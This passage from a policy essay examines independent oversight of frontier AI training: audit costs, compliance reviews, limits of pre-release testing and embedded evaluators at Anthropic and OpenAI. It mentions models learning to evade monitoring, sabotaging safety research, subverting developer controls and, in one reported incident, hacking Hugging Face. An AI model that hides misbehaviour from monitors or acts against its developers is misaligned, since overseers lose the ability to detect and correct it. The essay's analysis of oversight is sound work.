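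Cost is a serious concern for a small business that uses AI to sort job applications, but much less so for the largest AI developers. Suppose making one realistic error and having a second expert confirm it takes three hours of expert time, at $150 an hour. A test with 200 errors then costs $90,000, and four a year cost $360,000. For a developer with yearly revenue of $500 million, that is less than 0.1 per cent. Blind audits cost more, because someone has to train the flawed models and several auditors have to spend days on them, so they might happen once a year.

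Reviewing well enough to pass the test is likely to cost more than running it. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* caught 32 per cent of errors with one lookup, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine. If human reviewers followed the same pattern and each lookup took 3 minutes, 10,000 reviews would take 500 hours to catch about a third of the errors and 4,500 hours to catch them all. Checking long proofs or large programs would take far longer. A detection requirement would let the developer choose to pay for those hours, build better tools for its reviewers, or train its models on work that people can check more easily.

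Some of the work will be too advanced for anyone to plant a convincing error in it, so the detection rate won't cover it. Developers could therefore report what share of their training tasks this applies to. That share will probably grow.

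## Who is able to check AI developers, and how independent are they?

Planting errors in a developer's training data, or searching a training run for failures that its monitors missed, requires outsiders who understand the work and can see the records. Governments, nonprofits and commercial firms could supply them. Most of these organizations have either the legal right to see the records or the skill to understand them, but very few have both.

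### Public bodies

The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest legal powers, but it needs people who know what to ask for. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents, has a contract to help the Office with methods for assessing that risk.

UK AISI has technical staff who run their own experiments. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI company. But no British law obliges a developer to give the institute access. The US government likewise set up its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, to work with developers by voluntary agreement. The US state agencies that receive safety frameworks can insist on the documents, but they have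 no duty to employ anyone who understands training.

Public and private checkers are connected. METR advises the AI Office, and UK AISI partners with METR and helps fund it. Sharing expertise makes sense when there is so little of it (METR's website lists 25 technical staff). But if METR has overlooked a way for models to evade monitoring, the governments that rely on its methods may overlook it too.

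### Reviewing a company against its own framework

A compliance review checks whether a company follows its safety framework. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) worked out how an outsider could conduct one and compared six kinds of reviewer. The table shows how they rated each kind on three of their five criteria.

| | Knows AI | Knows compliance reviewing | Can handle secrets |
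|---|---|---|---|
| **Big Four accounting firms** | Low | High | High |
| **AI evaluators, such as METR** | High | Low | Medium |
| **Consulting firms** | Low | Low | High |
| **AI audit firms** | Medium | Medium | Low |
| **Security audit firms** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Law firms** | Low | Medium | Medium |

These scores are the researchers' own judgements, and at least one of them works for METR. Still, nobody scores high on both AI and compliance, which is a reason to pair an accounting firm with an AI evaluator, as Homewood and colleagues suggest. But when two firms share a review, each can leave a problem to the other.

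The reviewer can draw on four kinds of evidence. For example, if a framework promises that people will re-check a share of an AI judge's scores during training, structural evidence such as an organisation chart would show that a team has this job. Procedural evidence would include the team's written instructions and internal reports. The reviewer would get operational evidence by interviewing the people who do the checking, and technical evidence by examining the scores and the monitoring system. A reviewer who looks only at the organisation chart and the instructions can't tell whether anyone does the re-checking.

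Homewood and colleagues describe a "minimalist" review in which an accounting firm looks only at structural evidence, and the company announces that a review took place but doesn't delay any action because of the findings. A company could complete this review without changing any decision, and the public wouldn't learn the result. In a "comprehensive" review, accountants and AI experts examine all four kinds of evidence every year. The company publishes a summary, gives detailed results to a few key outsiders, and holds back certain actions until it complies in the most important areas.

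Much of the burden of a review is people's time. Senior managers negotiate the terms, lawyers oversee what the company shares, and staff sit for interviews. Some of this work takes as long at a small company as at a large one, so reviews are a greater burden for small developers.

A review can also reach the wrong answer. Auditors want to keep large clients, and a reviewer who sells the company consulting or model testing has more business to lose. Employees may hold back because they fear reprisals, expect nothing to change, or would profit from a successful release. Some promises will be too vague to check. Homewood and colleagues suggest requiring reviewers to point these out, which would at least show the company what to rewrite.

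Even a thorough compliance review doesn't establish whether the framework is adequate. Homewood and colleagues treat that as a separate task, an adequacy review. The yearly audit in Illinois doesn't establish adequacy either.

### What tests of a finished model can't show

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested a model only shortly before its release. In June 2026 METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated the length of task the model could complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider either figure reliable. In the same month METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 hard software tasks and found that they weren't enough to show the limit of what the model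 could do.

Judging from a finished model whether its developer oversaw the training well is even harder than measuring the model's abilities. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents and the company had shared them. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since training could have taught the model to avoid detection. From outside, such a model would look the same as a well-behaved one. METR wrote that testing before release can't settle which it is, because doing so "requires deep access to internal systems".

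Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that a model can do harm inside the company long before its release. Apollo, which tests models for signs that they are working against their developers, cites an incident that made headlines in July 2026, in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The problem arose in development, long before the version that outsiders would have tested.

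Evaluators have been gaining more access to AI developers' internal material for some time. For one review of an Anthropic risk report, METR read five passages the company had removed from the public version, saw a draft of an internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). In a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

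### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuous access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave the team's six members equipment and a place to work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

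Three weeks later, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The assessment covers little of how the company oversees training, but it shows what an evaluator with inside access can add. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic had told the public in August that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, a correction nobody could have made from the public version.

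However, the public has to take much of METR's assessment on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss.

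A committee of the British Parliament asked about the cuts. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company couldn't give the committee the full report, and added, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." The audit therefore has no back-check, and if METR misread the evidence, outsiders would struggle to find out.

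Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is the wrong checker because it is too small, has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take back, and is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. This is a good argument against relying on METR alone, but a weaker one against giving it access, since METR corrected Anthropic's public account within weeks.

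### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four organisations, each with its own task: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms.

METR will study OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores. It will look for misbehaviour, including cases that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. It can question versions of the model saved during the run and read the monitoring records, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed limits.

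Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at the company. They will examine whether training rewards a model for subverting its developer's controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's staff will get six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts from past training. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The announcement says this is not "employee-like" access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

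Goodfire studies the inner workings of models and will help monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Who selects the reviewer** | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves the individual staff from Transluce |
| **Who pays** | METR takes no money from AI companies, but uses their models free of charge | METR and Transluce take no payment; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
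| **What they can inspect** | Access like an employee's | An agreed scope for each |
| **Who controls publication** | METR, but Anthropic can require cuts | Apollo and Transluce write their own reports, but OpenAI can ask for cuts; Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| **Who re-checks the reviewer** | No announced back-check | No announced back-check; a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets Transluce's full findings |

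AI safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's new AI safety programme falls far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees, but is glad the programme exists, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to create it.

Apollo can't publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps gossip out of the reports, but it also restricts what Apollo can publish from an engineer who knows which test went badly. Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, and a report with a dozen such refusals would itself be informative.

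Transluce can take complaints about access to the committee that receives its full findings. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign page, reports that all but two of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The committee may be more independent than the board as a whole, but it is part of the organisation under review.

### How much of this concerns training?

Three of the OpenAI pilots directly concern training. Apollo will look at what training rewards, Goodfire will monitor training runs in progress, and METR will search a run for failures. Transluce will mostly assess the tests OpenAI gives its models after the main training, though it can also read transcripts from training. At Anthropic, Amodei's promise covers training, but METR's first report there was about the pace of research.

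METR could use its own search to estimate roughly what share of bad episodes OpenAI's monitors catch, without anyone planting errors. Suppose the monitors flagged 80 bad episodes in a run, and METR found 50, of which the monitors had flagged 40, or 80 per cent. If that rate holds for the whole run, it contained about 100 bad episodes (80 divided by 0.8), and about 10 of them escaped both searches. The true total will be higher if METR and the monitors tend to miss the same subtle cases, which is quite likely when both use similar AI tools to search.

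None of the four tasks is to measure how often the people and AI judges who score a model's answers make mistakes. Apollo may find such mistakes when it studies what training rewards, but a legal requirement on oversight of training would need someone to count them.

### Could checking become a profession?

Anthropic chose METR, and OpenAI chose its four assessors. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that someone other than the developer should choose the reviewer and handle its payment. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a regulator could pick each year's reviewer from an approved list.

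The cost would be manageable for a large developer. METR (2025) said that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. A levy of 0.1 per cent on a developer with yearly revenue of $10 billion would pay for two of them. Much larger sums are expected from the developers' side. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It also acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. If Anthropic's share becomes a large part of evaluators' income, they will find it hard to lose Anthropic as a client.

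Assigning reviewers is harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where many auditors could take the same readings. Goodfire and Transluce do different work, so a random draw could send a developer the wrong specialist. There are also very few specialists. If the six people at Anthropic come from METR's 25 technical staff, one company is using about a quarter of them, and METR has also promised OpenAI two assessments. A regulator could ease the shortage by dividing the work. Accountants can determine whether a company paused a run when its plan required it, while the experts judge whether the plan would have caught the problem.

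Accreditation would keep out incompetent reviewers if someone could define what reviewers should know. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that anyone can yet. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make the kind of structured claims an auditor could verify. An exam based on current methods could also keep those methods in use after they stop working. Accreditation also may not prevent dishonesty, since Gujarat's auditors had degrees and certificates and still invented readings.

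A licence could instead require candidates to examine several models and identify which ones have a hidden flaw. Rules of conduct can also be set before the science is settled. Transluce will report on its working conditions at OpenAI using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods.

Developers have good reason to worry about security, because a reviewer who knows a company's defences is an attractive target. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents of its own. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an opening left by mistake. METR believes that neither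 group got anything sensitive, and treated both incidents as near misses. When reviewers work on the company's premises and equipment, as METR does at Anthropic, a breach at their own office would expose less.

Trade secrets are a reason to limit what the public reads, but a second expert can check a report without publishing it. METR (2026) rehearses awkward questions with new staff and lets only the people evaluating an unreleased model see its outputs. A government institute could work under similar rules. Anthropic already cooperates with UK AISI, so it could let a few of the institute's staff read METR's full report and say publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions. This would give Parliament a second opinion without revealing the secrets.

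All of these arrangements depend on the developers' goodwill. Their terms have improved without a law. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) said that the company reviewed and approved what its assessors published, whereas Apollo now says that OpenAI can't ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. But a company that improves its terms voluntarily can also make them worse. METR warned in June that the public shouldn't treat its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block some of METR's conclusions.

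A legislature could give approved reviewers a right of access that the developer can't withdraw, and make the developer justify each cut to a regulator. Getting employees to talk would be harder. Koch, who helps whistleblowers at AI companies, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that recent firings at OpenAI show the danger of leaving oversight to the companies. Whatever the reasons for those firings, people who have watched colleagues lose their jobs are likely to be careful about what they tell an evaluator who works alongside them.
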